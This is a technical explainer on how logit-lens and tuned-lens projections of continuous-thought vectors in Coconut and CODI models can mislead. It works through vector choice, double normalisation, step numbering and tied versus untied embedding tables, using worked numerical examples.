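# Reading continuous thoughts with the logit lens and tuned lens: how projection onto the vocabulary misleads

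## Continuous thoughts and the lenses used to read them

A large language model usually works through a hard problem by writing out the steps as text, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Some experimental models instead take the internal vector that would ordinarily produce the next word and feed it straight back in as the next input, without choosing a word. They repeat this several times and return to words only for the answer. Each vector fed back this way is called a *continuous thought*. A handful of these vectors can replace dozens of written words, and in principle a vector can carry more information than a single word, but the intermediate steps can no longer be read as text.

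To study what continuous thoughts contain, researchers have mostly used tools that turn a vector into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. The best known are the logit lens and the tuned lens. Both come from research on ordinary text generation, and whether their word lists mean the same thing for a continuous thought depends on how the model uses the vector in each setting.

### One step of ordinary generation

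A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

To produce the next token, the model looks up the latest token's row in the *input embedding matrix*, W_E, a table with one row per token. The row is a vector of d numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in the largest). The model adds information about the token's position, then passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, partly by drawing on earlier positions through attention and partly by transforming the vector on its own. A normalisation step then rescales the result to give the *final-layer state*, h, which also has d numbers.

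The way back to words runs through another table, the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which also has one row per token. The model takes the dot product of h with every row and so obtains one score per token. These scores are the *logits*:

logits = W_U h

A token scores high when its row points in much the same direction as h. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

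p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit j)

The program running the model picks a token, which under greedy decoding is the most probable one, and the cycle starts again from that token's row in W_E. GPT-2 uses the same table for W_E and W_U, a design known as *tied embeddings*. Untied models learn the two tables separately.

Choosing a token discards information. Suppose the model gives 51% to "9" and 49% to "180", and the program picks "9". The next position receives the embedding row for "9" as its input, just as it would if the probability were 99%. Later positions can still attend to the intermediate states stored for the earlier position, so the information about "180" is not entirely lost, but the input doesn't include it.

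### What Coconut and CODI change

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this detour through the vocabulary. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), leaves the network's layers as they are and alters one step. While the model reasons silently, h goes in where a row of W_E would have gone. If e(x) stands for the embedding of token x, the sequence of inputs looks like this, with the silent stretch in the middle:

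e(x_1), …, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, …, then token embeddings again

The substitution is mechanically possible because h and the rows of W_E have the same length. One special token marks the start of the continuous thoughts and another marks the end. A *latent position* is a position in the sequence whose input is a continuous thought.

A pretrained model has not been trained on continuous thoughts as inputs, so it needs training to use them. Hao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on problems with written solutions. In later stages they replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remained. At each stage they calculated the training loss only on the remaining text, masking the question and the thoughts. Because a chain of vectors involves no discrete choice, the error signal can flow back through it, but it reaches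 a thought only through the later tokens that the thought helped to predict. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective trains a thought to make the rest of the reasoning easier to predict, not to compress the written step it replaced.

On GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, Coconut answered 34.1% correctly. A model trained to answer immediately reached 16.5%, and one that wrote out its reasoning reached 42.9% but generated 25 tokens per problem, compared with about eight for Coconut. On ProsQA, a set of graph puzzles that the same authors designed to require planning, Coconut scored 97.0% and the model that wrote out its reasoning scored 77.5%.

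Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the loop but added a small trained network, made of two layers of artificial neurons and a normalisation, that transforms h before it enters the model again. The training also differs. One model learns both a teacher's task, writing out the full solution, and a student's task, producing six continuous thoughts and then the answer. An extra loss term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token just before the answer, the colon in "The answer is:". As in Coconut, the thoughts have no target of their own. Built on GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% on GSM8k, close to the 44.1% that Shen and colleagues measured for written reasoning.

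The small network contributes little to that score, since accuracy fell only to 42.5% without it. It matters more to anyone who wants to read the thoughts, because each step now offers two vectors, one on either side of the network. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, cover both methods with one formula:

next input = g(h)

In Coconut g does nothing and returns h unchanged. In CODI it is the trained network.

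### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is older than either method. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, proposed stopping GPT-2 partway through its layers and treating the unfinished state as if it were the last one. For the state h_ℓ at layer ℓ, the lens applies the final normalisation and then the unembedding matrix:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(h_ℓ)

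Softmax turns the result into probabilities, as before. Analysts usually report only the k highest-scoring tokens, called a *top-k readout*, where k is often 1, 5 or 10.

This is sensible on ordinary text, because training pushes h, at every position, to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. At the last layer, the lens involves no interpretation because it repeats the calculation by which the model produces its output. At earlier layers it is an approximation. It relies on each layer adding to a running vector instead of writing a new one, which tends to keep the meaning of each direction the same from layer to layer. The approximation worked well for GPT-2. nostalgebraist found that the readouts often went from nonsense or shallow guesses in the early layers to something close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for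 instance, some layers favoured the continuation "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive". nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) added a learned affine map (A, b), called a *translator*, for each layer, so that the readout becomes LogitLens(A h_ℓ + b). They fitted each translator on ordinary text to reproduce the model's final prediction from the state at its layer.

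### The word the model would output and the work the vector does

In Coconut, a continuous thought h is the final-layer state after the last normalisation, so the logit lens reduces to W_U h, where W_U is the unembedding matrix. This product returns exactly the scores the model would use if it had to output a word at that point. In ordinary generation, an analyst could rely on these scores alone, because training shaped h to output a word.

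A continuous thought serves as input to further computation, and nothing in the method uses its logits. Hao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both ran a fixed number of thoughts and inserted the closing marker themselves, so no word is chosen using W_U h at the latent positions. Coconut's loss also doesn't reward correct scores there. In defining the method, Hao and colleagues say that the next-token distribution at these positions "is not defined" because they do not intend the thought to be translated back into language. They add that one can still calculate softmax(W_U h) "for probing purposes".

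The vector's effect as an input depends on weights other than W_U. At the next position, the first layer multiplies the vector by learned weights that determine which positions attention draws from and what information it passes on, and the later layers build on the result. Two thoughts can therefore share a top token but lead to different computations, or have different top tokens and lead to the same answer. For example, a thought might hold the number 9 for use in the next multiplication, together with a signal that the first sentence of the question has been dealt with. A projection would probably print "9", but no single word corresponds to the signal, so it might appear as a stray token or not at all.

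There are still reasons to expect some overlap. Coconut starts from a language model, and its first training stage teaches that model to write out the solution, so the model already represents a step by its next word before the first continuous thought appears. Tied embeddings also help. If W_E and W_U are the same table, a thought that points towards the row for "9" gives "9" a high score and also resembles the input the model would have received after writing "9". Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, use this property of GPT-2 to justify reading Coconut with the logit lens. This is a fair argument for trying the lens on that model, but only an experiment can show how much of what a given thought does will appear in the readout.

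### The readings that made projection the usual tool

The first published reading of a Coconut thought concerns a word problem whose answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. Hao and colleagues decoded the first continuous thought into vocabulary tokens and found "180", "180" with a leading space, and "9" near the top. Either number could be the first step of the solution, since 3 × 60 = 180 and 3 × 3 = 9. They concluded that the thought held the first intermediate values of the calculation and encoded a distribution over different ways of working the problem.

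They offered this as an "intuitive interpretation", which is attractive but rests on a single case. The list also fits a more modest account, in which the vector is close to what the model would have produced just before writing its first intermediate number, when more than one number was still likely. Under that account, the readout correctly shows what the model would have written. We still don't know whether the following steps use 9, 180, or both.

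Their better-known claim concerns the ProsQA graph puzzles, each of which lists invented categories and how they nest ("every lempus is a …") and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to. In their example, Alex belongs directly to four categories: lempus, grimpus, zhorpus and sterpus. Only some of the paths upwards from these reach the right answer. Hao and colleagues let the model have one continuous thought, forced it back into language, and measured the probability it gave each category as the A in its next sentence, which takes the form "every A is a B". Lempus got 0.33, grimpus 0.32, zhorpus 0.16 and sterpus 0.01. After two thoughts, most of the probability had moved to "rorpus", a category one level further up.

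Hao and colleagues interpret these numbers as a breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a tree level by level. In their interpretation, the first thought keeps three candidates open and has nearly eliminated sterpus, which leads nowhere, and the second thought narrows the choice. They reported the same pattern across the whole test set, with probability spread across the top candidates after one thought and more concentrated after two.

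These figures were computed after the model had taken the thought as an input and resumed writing, not by projecting the thought. Because the invented names span several tokens, the probabilities of successive tokens were multiplied together. Later descriptions tend to omit this detail. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes the node probabilities as coming from latent tokens after vocabulary projection, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the evidence as logit-lens probing. Forcing the model to resume writing lets the thought act as an input, which a projection never does. But it also lets the model use the question again, so the probabilities mix what the thought contributed with what the model could have computed from the prompt alone. Aswal and colleagues later found the same search-like pattern in a model with no continuous thoughts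 to feed back.

CODI contains the most systematic of the early readings. Shen and colleagues took the last hidden state at each thought, scored it against the embedding table as if the model were about to write a word there, and kept the top five tokens. In their worked example, the thoughts decode to 20, 7 and 27 before a final answer of 9. They also looked at which tokens each thought attended to, and often found among them the numbers that went into a result. For instance, the thought that decoded to "7" attended to "1" and "7". Other thoughts, between the readable ones, decoded to tokens that seemed meaningless. Shen and colleagues suggested that these thoughts act as placeholders or transitional states while the model finishes a calculation.

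For the problems the model answered correctly, they then compared the decoded values with the intermediate results in the reference solution. The two matched in 97.1% of problems with one intermediate step, 83.9% of those with two and 75.0% of those with three. On this basis, they claimed that CODI's reasoning stays interpretable even though it is no longer expressed in words.

The percentages cover only problems the model answered correctly. The GPT-2 version solves 43.7% of GSM8k, so this excludes more than half of the test problems, including all the errors a reader would most want to understand. The percentages also show only that the right numbers can be found in the readout, not that the model computes its answer from them.

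In another experiment from the same paper, Shen and colleagues turned CODI's decoded patterns into a new set of written solutions and trained GPT-2 on them. GPT-2 reached 34.0% when the solutions contained only the intermediate results and 35.7% when they also included operators such as × and +, compared with CODI's 43.7%. They inferred that CODI learns something richer from its teacher than the decoded results convey. The experiment compares two ways of training, so it cannot show whether CODI stores this additional content in the thoughts or elsewhere in the network. The result is still evidence against the idea that the decoded tokens are simply the reasoning written in another form.

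Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the early interpretability evidence as limited case studies, but the method spread quickly. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues used it and other techniques to locate intermediate values in the third and fifth of six thoughts. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) applied it at CODI's thought positions to find when the correct intermediate value of a polynomial calculation becomes decodable.

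The logit lens was still in routine use in October 2026, when *Lapras* (2026) presented a model that reasons about time series with six continuous thoughts. Its logit-lens analysis measures the spread of the whole distribution instead of looking at particular words. On one example, the average entropy corresponded to about 22 equally likely tokens per thought, and the distribution became sharp only at the first token of the answer. *Lapras* interprets this as each thought keeping several candidate continuations in play. One would also expect a flat distribution if training never required a sharp one at those positions, as in Coconut, where the loss skips them. The entropy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

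### Projection artifacts

If the flatness comes from reading a next-token distribution where the model doesn't need one, it is a *projection artifact*, meaning a feature of the token readout that comes from the lens or how it was applied rather than from what the vector does in the model. Artifacts can make a thought look empty when the model is using it, or make it look like a line of arithmetic when the model is getting its answer another way.

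Misleading readings have three main sources. One is that an analyst may pair the wrong vector and matrix. CODI has one state before its small network and another after it, and an untied model has separate matrices for embedding input tokens and scoring output tokens. The same thought can therefore yield quite different words depending on which state and matrix the analyst combines.

The lens may also be *off-distribution*, meaning that it is applied to vectors unlike those it was fitted on. This is a particular worry with the tuned lens, because its translators are trained on ordinary text, with no guarantee that they work on states produced by feeding the model's own vectors back in as input.

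A short list of tokens can also be mistaken for a full description of the vector. A top-5 readout of GPT-2 shows five scores out of 50,257. Those five tokens may account for nearly all of the probability, but that probability only describes which token the model would output next. The next layer receives all 768 numbers in the vector and can use any of them.

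## Choosing which vector to read, and normalising it once

Papers often describe the vector they project as "the last hidden state". Hao and colleagues use the phrase for the vector that represents the model's reasoning, and Shen and colleagues use it for the vector they scored against the embedding table. The phrase is ambiguous because "last" can mean the last layer or the last position in the sequence, and Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documentation page uses it both ways. Even after settling the layer and position, an analyst can take the state before or after the final normalisation and, in CODI, before or after the small trained network. All these vectors have the same number of dimensions, so multiplying any of them by a vocabulary matrix produces a list of words without an error.

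### The vectors at a latent position

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and computes 13 vectors at every position, one that enters the first layer and one after each layer. When the model takes in six continuous thoughts, an analyst might call the final-layer vector at any of seven positions a thought. These are the six positions where the model takes in the thoughts, plus the marker that opens the silent stretch, which produces the first thought. The seven positions have 91 vectors in total, not counting the keys and values that attention uses.

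The usual choice is h, whose projection gives the word the model would output. Later positions can't attend to h itself, because attention uses the states that enter each layer and h doesn't enter any of them. It can influence the rest of the run only by becoming the next input. The seventh h never becomes an input, because the program inserts the closing marker instead.

In an example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the task is to work out how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut built on GPT-2, the top token was "30" for the second vector, "40" for the fifth and "70", the correct answer, for the seventh. The program discards the seventh vector, and replacing it with zeros would leave the answer unchanged. The "70" can therefore mislead a reader who takes it for the moment when the model finishes the sum. It may well reflect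 work done at that position, but that work can affect the answer only through states lower in the stack.

Coconut feeds h back unchanged, but CODI passes it through the trained network first. Shen and colleagues and Dilgren and Wiegreffe both read h in CODI, so they read a vector that the next step never receives directly. The network's only input is h, so it can't add information about the problem. But it can remove or weaken some of what h contains, or strengthen a component too faint to affect the top tokens. A number that is prominent in the readout of h may be much less prominent in the next input.

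Projecting the network's output instead can also mislead. A high score would mean that the vector resembles some token's row in the table, which might be informative if the model treated its thoughts like ordinary tokens. But Shen and colleagues suggest that the network probably helps by letting the model tell continuous thoughts from ordinary tokens. If they are right, training may have pushed the network's output away from the token embeddings, and a poor match with the vocabulary would be only weak evidence that the vector doesn't hold a number.

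On ordinary text, analysts use the logit lens to read inner-layer states as drafts of the next word. At a latent position, the lowest state is the incoming thought (plus position information, in GPT-2) and the highest is the outgoing one, so reading up through the layers shows one thought turning into another. A number that appears at a middle layer and is gone by the top could be an abandoned guess, but it could equally be a value that later positions pick up from that layer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* distinguishes when the model forms an intermediate value, where it represents the value, and how it stores and uses it. A projection of h is mainly evidence about where the value is represented, and only for one layer.

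Later positions attend to a latent position through its *keys* and *values*. At each layer, every attention head multiplies the state by learned weights to get a key, which affects how strongly later positions attend to this one, and a value, which holds the information they receive. The first token after the latent positions is the closing marker, whose input is an ordinary embedding, so information from the thoughts reaches the answer only through these keys and values.

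Keys and values are also the hardest vectors to translate into words. Hugging Face documents them as two arrays per layer, with a separate short vector for each head. In the smallest GPT-2, each of these vectors has 64 numbers, while a row of the unembedding matrix has 768, so they can't be projected directly. A key has no natural translation into a word, because it matters only through its match with the queries that later positions compute. An analyst can project a value by first multiplying it by the head's output weights, which gives a vector of 768 numbers. The resulting tokens are those the head would favour at a later position if the head attended only to this position and the remaining layers did not change its contribution.

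The diagrams in the CODI paper combine two of these vectors. To show what a thought attends to, Shen and colleagues label an earlier thought with its top decoded token, in the form "z_i = x". The attention weight depends on the key at the earlier thought's position, while x comes from projecting a final-layer state onto the vocabulary. A line from one thought to an earlier one labelled "7" therefore shows that the model attended to that position, but not that the information it received there was the number 7.

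### Normalising once

The final normalisation differs between model families. Llama models, a family from Meta on which several CODI studies build, use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation. It divides a vector by its typical size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain:

Norm(x)_i = gain_i · x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √(mean of the squared coordinates)

GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned offset at the end.

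A state from an inner layer is raw, so the logit lens has to normalise it. Whether to normalise the final state depends on the software, which may have done so already. Hugging Face's documentation warns that the last entry in the list of hidden states may differ from the separately returned "last hidden state", because some models normalise or otherwise process the final state before returning it. The general documentation doesn't list which models do this. In *Last layer hidden state*, a user on the company's forum asked whether the last of the 13 states returned by GPT-2 came before or after the final normalisation. In the library's GPT-2 code it comes after, and the list does not include the raw output of the twelfth layer.

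A typical script applies the final normalisation and then W_U to every returned state. This is correct for the inner layers, but it normalises the last entry twice, and that entry is usually the one of interest to anyone studying continuous thoughts.

The mistake can change the top token, as in a model with two coordinates, gains of (1, 4), and a raw final state of (1, 1). Its vocabulary has two tokens, whose rows in W_U are A = (3, 0.6) and B = (0, 1.2).

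The RMS of (1, 1) is 1, so normalising gives (1, 4). The scores are:

A: 3 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4

B: 0 × 1 + 1.2 × 4 = 4.8

The model prefers A, with a probability of about 65%. Now suppose the script normalises (1, 4) again. Its RMS is √8.5, or about 2.92. Dividing by this gives roughly (0.34, 1.37), and multiplying by the gains gives (0.34, 5.49). The scores become:

A: 3 × 0.34 + 0.6 × 5.49 ≈ 4.3

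B: 0 × 0.34 + 1.2 × 5.49 ≈ 6.6

B now comes first, with a probability of about 91%. The wrong readout is also the sharper one, so a sharp distribution doesn't show that the analyst has normalised correctly.

The change comes from applying the gains twice. Apart from an overall rescaling, two rounds of RMS normalisation multiply each coordinate by the square of its gain. If all the gains are equal, the second round changes nothing. The more they differ, the more the readout favours tokens whose unembedding rows lie along the high-gain coordinates. This bias affects every thought, so an analyst could mistake it for evidence that the thoughts always encode those tokens. With layer normalisation, the second round also adds the learned offset again.

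The mistake is easy to catch on ordinary text, because the last row of the lens should match the model's own logits, and comparing the two shows that they differ. Latent positions have no output word to prompt that comparison, and people expect some strange tokens there anyway, so the mistake is easier to miss. It is safest to run the script on ordinary text first, check that the scores match, and then use the same code on the thoughts.

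In their main text, Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their projection a "normalized dot product", which could refer to several calculations. Their appendix explains that they take the state after the last layer and the final normalisation and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, so they normalise once. In CODI, the trained network's output has already gone through that network's own layer normalisation, whose gains differ from those of the model's final normalisation. Applying the final normalisation as well would add a step that the model never performs on that vector.

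### Which thought is number three?

An analyst can choose the right vector, normalise it correctly, and still attribute the reading to the wrong step. Each thought is the output of one position and the input of the next, and researchers differ on whether to count from zero or one.

Another of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples makes this concrete. Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, and 4 yogurts cost $5. The reference solution is 2 × 30 = 60, then 60 ÷ 4 = 15, then 5 × 15 = 75. They projected the vectors that CODI, built on GPT-2, produced while solving it:

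| Input at this position | Vector produced, counting from zero | The same vector, counting from one | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| opening marker | 0 | 1st | 60 |
| vector 0 | 1 | 2nd | 17 |
| vector 1 | 2 | 3rd | 15 |
| vector 2 | 3 | 4th | 2 |
| vector 3 | 4 | 5th | 15 |
| vector 4 | 5 | 6th | >> |
| vector 5 | 6 | 7th | 15 |

The two intermediate results, 60 and 15, appear in every other row. These rows are the even steps if you count from zero and the odd steps if you count from one.

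A second shift is possible because positions can be named by their inputs or by their outputs. The first "15" is the output of the position whose input is vector 1, and it is the input to the position below it in the table. The upper position's layers compute 15, and the lower position computes its keys and values from the finished vector, so "the state at latent 2" could mean either position.

The original CODI paper seems to contain a slip of this sort. Shen and colleagues number the six thoughts z1 to z6 and say that z2 decodes to "7". But in that example, a thought that decodes to "20" and then a meaningless one come before the "7", so the "7" should be z3 or later. The 2 may count from zero, which would fit the pattern in the table, or it may count only the readable thoughts.

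An algorithm can also depend on the numbering. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search procedure looks for the numbers used to compute each decoded result. It looks one vector back for Coconut and two back for CODI, because CODI's results tend to be separated by another vector. With the wrong offset, the search would examine the in-between vectors and could miss steps that the readout contains.

### How a counting error can produce odd and even steps

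Cywinski and colleagues found the two intermediate values of three-step problems in the third and fifth vectors of a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. They count the vector produced at the opening marker as the first, so these are vectors 2 and 4 when counting from zero. A later series of blog posts on the same trained model, which numbers the vectors from 0, reports that the target numbers appeared among the top tokens most often at vectors 2 and 4.

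These are probably the same two vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who also count from zero, trained their own CODI model on the same base, and their results support the match. In a problem with the steps 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, they found 17 at vector 2 and 39 at vector 4. This isn't quite conclusive, because Cywinski and colleagues refer to seven vectors in one place and to "the third and fifth of six" in another, so their count may start at a different vector.

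The blog posts instead equated "third and fifth" with their own vectors 3 and 5, whose token distributions were unusually flat. There seemed to be two kinds of step. Vectors 2 and 4 showed readable numbers and seemed to store them, while vectors 3 and 5 seemed to do the calculating. In patching experiments by Cywinski and colleagues, replacing the third and fifth vectors reduced accuracy, which appeared to confirm that vectors 3 and 5 were special.

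Correcting the count removes most of this agreement. The vectors with readable numbers are the ones that mattered in the patching experiments, and the flat distributions come from neighbouring vectors. Those neighbours might still do some calculation, but a flat distribution is weak evidence of it, as with the thoughts in *Lapras*.

There was reason to expect the alternation discussed in the posts. In *Scratchpad Thinking*, Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025) argue that CODI stores numbers at even-numbered steps and operates on them at odd-numbered ones. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the even steps, and when they forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the odd ones. Neither result relies on a vocabulary readout. The alternation may well be real in the GPT-2 version of CODI they studied. However, the yogurt example would seem to support it under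 either numbering, since the readable numbers are at the storage steps if we count from zero and at the calculation steps if we count from one. A readout can support a claim about odd and even steps only if both studies start counting at the same vector.

The pattern also may not be general. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar alternation in CODI on GPT-2, but no clear one in CODI on Llama and none in Coconut. In the crossword problem, Coconut's intermediate results came at vectors 1 and 4 (counting from zero), one odd position and one even.

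Others can therefore compare a reading with their own only if the model, the vector, the layer, the normalisation and the numbering are recorded. The first "15" in the table, for example, comes from CODI on GPT-2, with the weights that Shen and colleagues released. The vector is h, before the trained network, taken from the output of layer 12 with the final normalisation applied once. It is vector 2, counting from zero at the opening marker and naming each vector by the position that produced it.

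## Choosing between the input and the output vocabulary matrix

The logit lens compares a continuous thought with the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U. Because the thought is fed back to the model as an input, an analyst could instead compare it with the rows of the input embedding matrix W_E to find which ordinary input it most resembles. With tied embeddings, both comparisons use the same rows, but in an untied model the same vector can match different tokens in W_U and W_E.

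### One vector, two nearest tokens

Take a model whose vectors have two numbers and whose vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Row in W_U | Row in W_E |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (−1, −0.5) |

Suppose a continuous thought is h = (3, 1). The logit lens takes its dot product with each row of W_U:

A: 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6

B: 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1

C: −1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = −4

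Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 99.3% for A.

To find the nearest ordinary input, the analyst can compute the cosine between h and each row of W_E. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions and runs from −1 to 1. The length of h is √10, or about 3.16, which gives:

A: 1 / 3.16 ≈ 0.32

B: 3 / 3.16 ≈ 0.95

C: −3.5 / (3.16 × 1.12) ≈ −0.99

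If the model had to output a word here, it would almost certainly output A, yet the vector resembles the input embedding for B. Both calculations are correct. Training shapes the rows of W_U to pick out the next token from a final-layer state, and the rows of W_E to serve as input to the first layer. In an untied model, a token's two rows need not point in the same direction.

This doesn't mean that the model will treat the thought as B. It might before any training on continuous thoughts, when its first layer has only handled rows of W_E. But Coconut trains the model on its own states, so the layers can learn to respond to (3, 1) as they would to A, or in a way that matches neither token. The W_U reading describes an output that the model never produces, while the resemblance found with W_E may no longer affect how the model processes the thought. If a paper reports only a projection "onto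 the vocabulary", readers have to guess whether it used W_U or W_E.

### Which models share a table

Tying is mostly a way to save parameters in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two tables make up over 73% of the parameters in the 70M Pythia model but only about 9% in the 2.8B one. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models tie their embeddings. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties them in the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models and separates them from 8B upwards, while the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 separate them at every size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied.

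Much of the early work on reading continuous thoughts used GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B, both of which are tied, meaning they use the same table for input and output. When Shen and colleagues scored CODI's thoughts on GPT-2 against "the embedding table", the phrase was therefore unambiguous. The choice matters when someone reuses a GPT-2 script on a larger model, which may have two different tables. Picking the wrong table, like picking the wrong vector, causes no error. Because models in the same family can differ in this respect, it is safer to compare the two tables in the loaded model than to rely on the model's name.

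Lopardo and colleagues also measured the cosine between each token's input row and its output row. It averaged 0.012 in an untied OLMo model with about a billion parameters and −0.001 in Pythia 2.8B. Two tables can have cosines near zero and still hold the same arrangement of tokens in rotated coordinates, so Lopardo and colleagues searched for the best rotation, which raised the averages to 0.440 and 0.456. Allowing any linear map raised them to 0.574 and 0.518. The two tables therefore share some structure, but no linear map turns one into the other.

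A tied table serves as both the input and the output table, but it resembles an output table more. After the best linear map, the rows of a tied OLMo model had an average cosine of 0.719 with the output rows of the untied model and 0.525 with its input rows. A second pair of models gave 0.637 and 0.507. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this bias to the error signal from the output side, which dominates early in training. The bias shrank when they strengthened the signal from the input side. An analyst who uses a tied table to describe an input is therefore using a table shaped mainly by training for output.

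### Translating from one table to the other

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran into the mismatch for a practical reason. In their system, LatentMAS, several copies of a language model take roles such as planner and critic, and pass each other internal states instead of text. Each copy produces continuous thoughts by feeding final-layer states back in, much as Coconut does, but without any training to prepare the model for them. To make the states more like ordinary inputs, LatentMAS first multiplies them by an alignment matrix, W_a:

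next input = h W_a, where W_a = W_U⁺ W_E

Here h is a row of numbers, and W_U⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of W_U, used because W_U has far more rows than columns and so has no ordinary inverse. W_a is the linear map that brings the output rows as close as possible to the corresponding input rows, measured by total squared error over the vocabulary. It depends only on the model's weights and is a d × d matrix (1,024 × 1,024 in Qwen3-0.6B).

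In the three-token example, W_a maps any vector (x, y) to (y, x/2). It maps A's output row, (2, 0), to A's input row, (0, 1), and also maps B's and C's output rows to their input rows. It maps h = (3, 1) to (1, 1.5), which has a cosine of 0.83 with A's input row and 0.55 with B's, so the nearest input row changes from B to A.

Zou and colleagues explain why in their derivation. They assume that h is a weighted sum of output rows, up to an overall scale, and that the ideal input is the same weighted sum of input rows. In the example, h equals 1.5 times A's output row plus 1 times B's, and (1, 1.5) equals 1.5 times A's input row plus 1 times B's. The map keeps the weights and replaces the output rows with input rows. The weights also show that B contributes substantially to h, although the logit lens gave it a probability of less than 1%.

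The fit is perfect here only because the example has three conveniently chosen tokens. In a real model, a single map has to fit the whole vocabulary. Lopardo and colleagues found averages of 0.574 and 0.518, which suggest a much rougher fit, though they fitted their map in the opposite direction, from input rows to output rows.

W_a provides a weak check on the logit lens. One could map the thought with W_a, compare the result with W_E, and see whether the same token comes first, but the map is built to send output rows to input rows, so the two readings should often agree whatever the thought does in the model. The mapped reading also describes a real input only in a system that applies the map, such as LatentMAS. An untied Coconut model would never receive the mapped vector (1, 1.5) as input.

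### With tied embeddings, the map does nothing

If W_U and W_E are the same table W, the formula for the alignment matrix becomes:

W_a = (WᵀW)⁻¹ WᵀW = I

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. The only condition is that W has full rank, meaning that its rows extend in d independent directions. Under that condition W_a corrects nothing, because there is no second table to translate into.

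Real embedding tables can come close to failing this condition. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that a few directions account for most of the variation in the embedding tables of several models, which they describe as a low *effective* rank. The remaining directions are weak, but W_a is still exactly the identity as long as none is missing altogether.

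The full version, in the appendix of Zou and colleagues' paper, adds a scale factor β and a small constant λ. The map divides its result by β, the length of h relative to the average length of an input row. The constant λ is added for numerical stability and shrinks the weak directions, so that a direction of strength s in the table keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of its size. In a tied model, the map therefore divides h by β and shrinks it slightly more because of λ.

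Dividing by β can be a large correction. In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) measured vector lengths in Qwen3-1.7B, which uses the same matrix for its input and output vocabulary. The final-layer states still had an average length of about 45, compared with about 3 for the input embeddings, which they report as a roughly 14-fold gap.

In the LatentMAS paper's plots for a set of medical exam questions, the raw final-layer states lie away from the input embeddings, and the mapped states lie close to them again. One of the plotted models, Qwen3-4B, is also tied, so if the software follows the formula in the appendix, the improvement for that model comes from rescaling and damping, not from any translation between tables. Zou and colleagues also report that the map raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three benchmarks. That is a reason to use the map when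 feeding states back into an unprepared model, but it is little evidence about whether the mapped vectors are easier to read.

Rescaling divides every score in a readout by the same number, so it keeps the tokens in the same order but can change their probabilities a great deal. Dividing the scores 6, 1 and −4 from the first example by 14 lowers A's probability from 99.3% to about 46%. Anyone measuring the entropy of thoughts after such a correction would find nearly flat distributions and might conclude that the model was undecided, even though the correction had only shortened the vectors.

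Normalisation partly protects the model from differences in vector length. In Llama and Qwen models, each layer normalises its input, so the first layer's attention depends mainly on the vector's direction. But each layer adds its results to the original vector, not the normalised copy. If that vector is 14 times as long as usual, the early layers change its direction much less than they would for a word.

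Final-layer states and token embeddings differ in more than length. Deng and colleagues compared them in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, another tied model, on grade-school maths problems. The two formed clearly separate clouds when plotted along their main directions of variation, with different means and variances. The researchers suggest that this may be one reason for Coconut's limited performance, since the first layers have learned to process only token embeddings.

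Su and colleagues saw a more dramatic failure in a model that recommends products by generating product codes. They trained every continuous thought to predict the first part of the correct code through the output table, and fed the raw state back in as the next input. Training broke down within the first pass through the data. It became stable when they replaced the raw state with a weighted average of 64 learned vectors initialised from the vocabulary. They attribute the failure to their setting and point out that Coconut and CODI do not train their thoughts through the output table. Still, their model was tied, so it used the same table for input and output, and a state trained for output did not work as an input.

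### Does a shared table turn the logit lens into a cosine measure?

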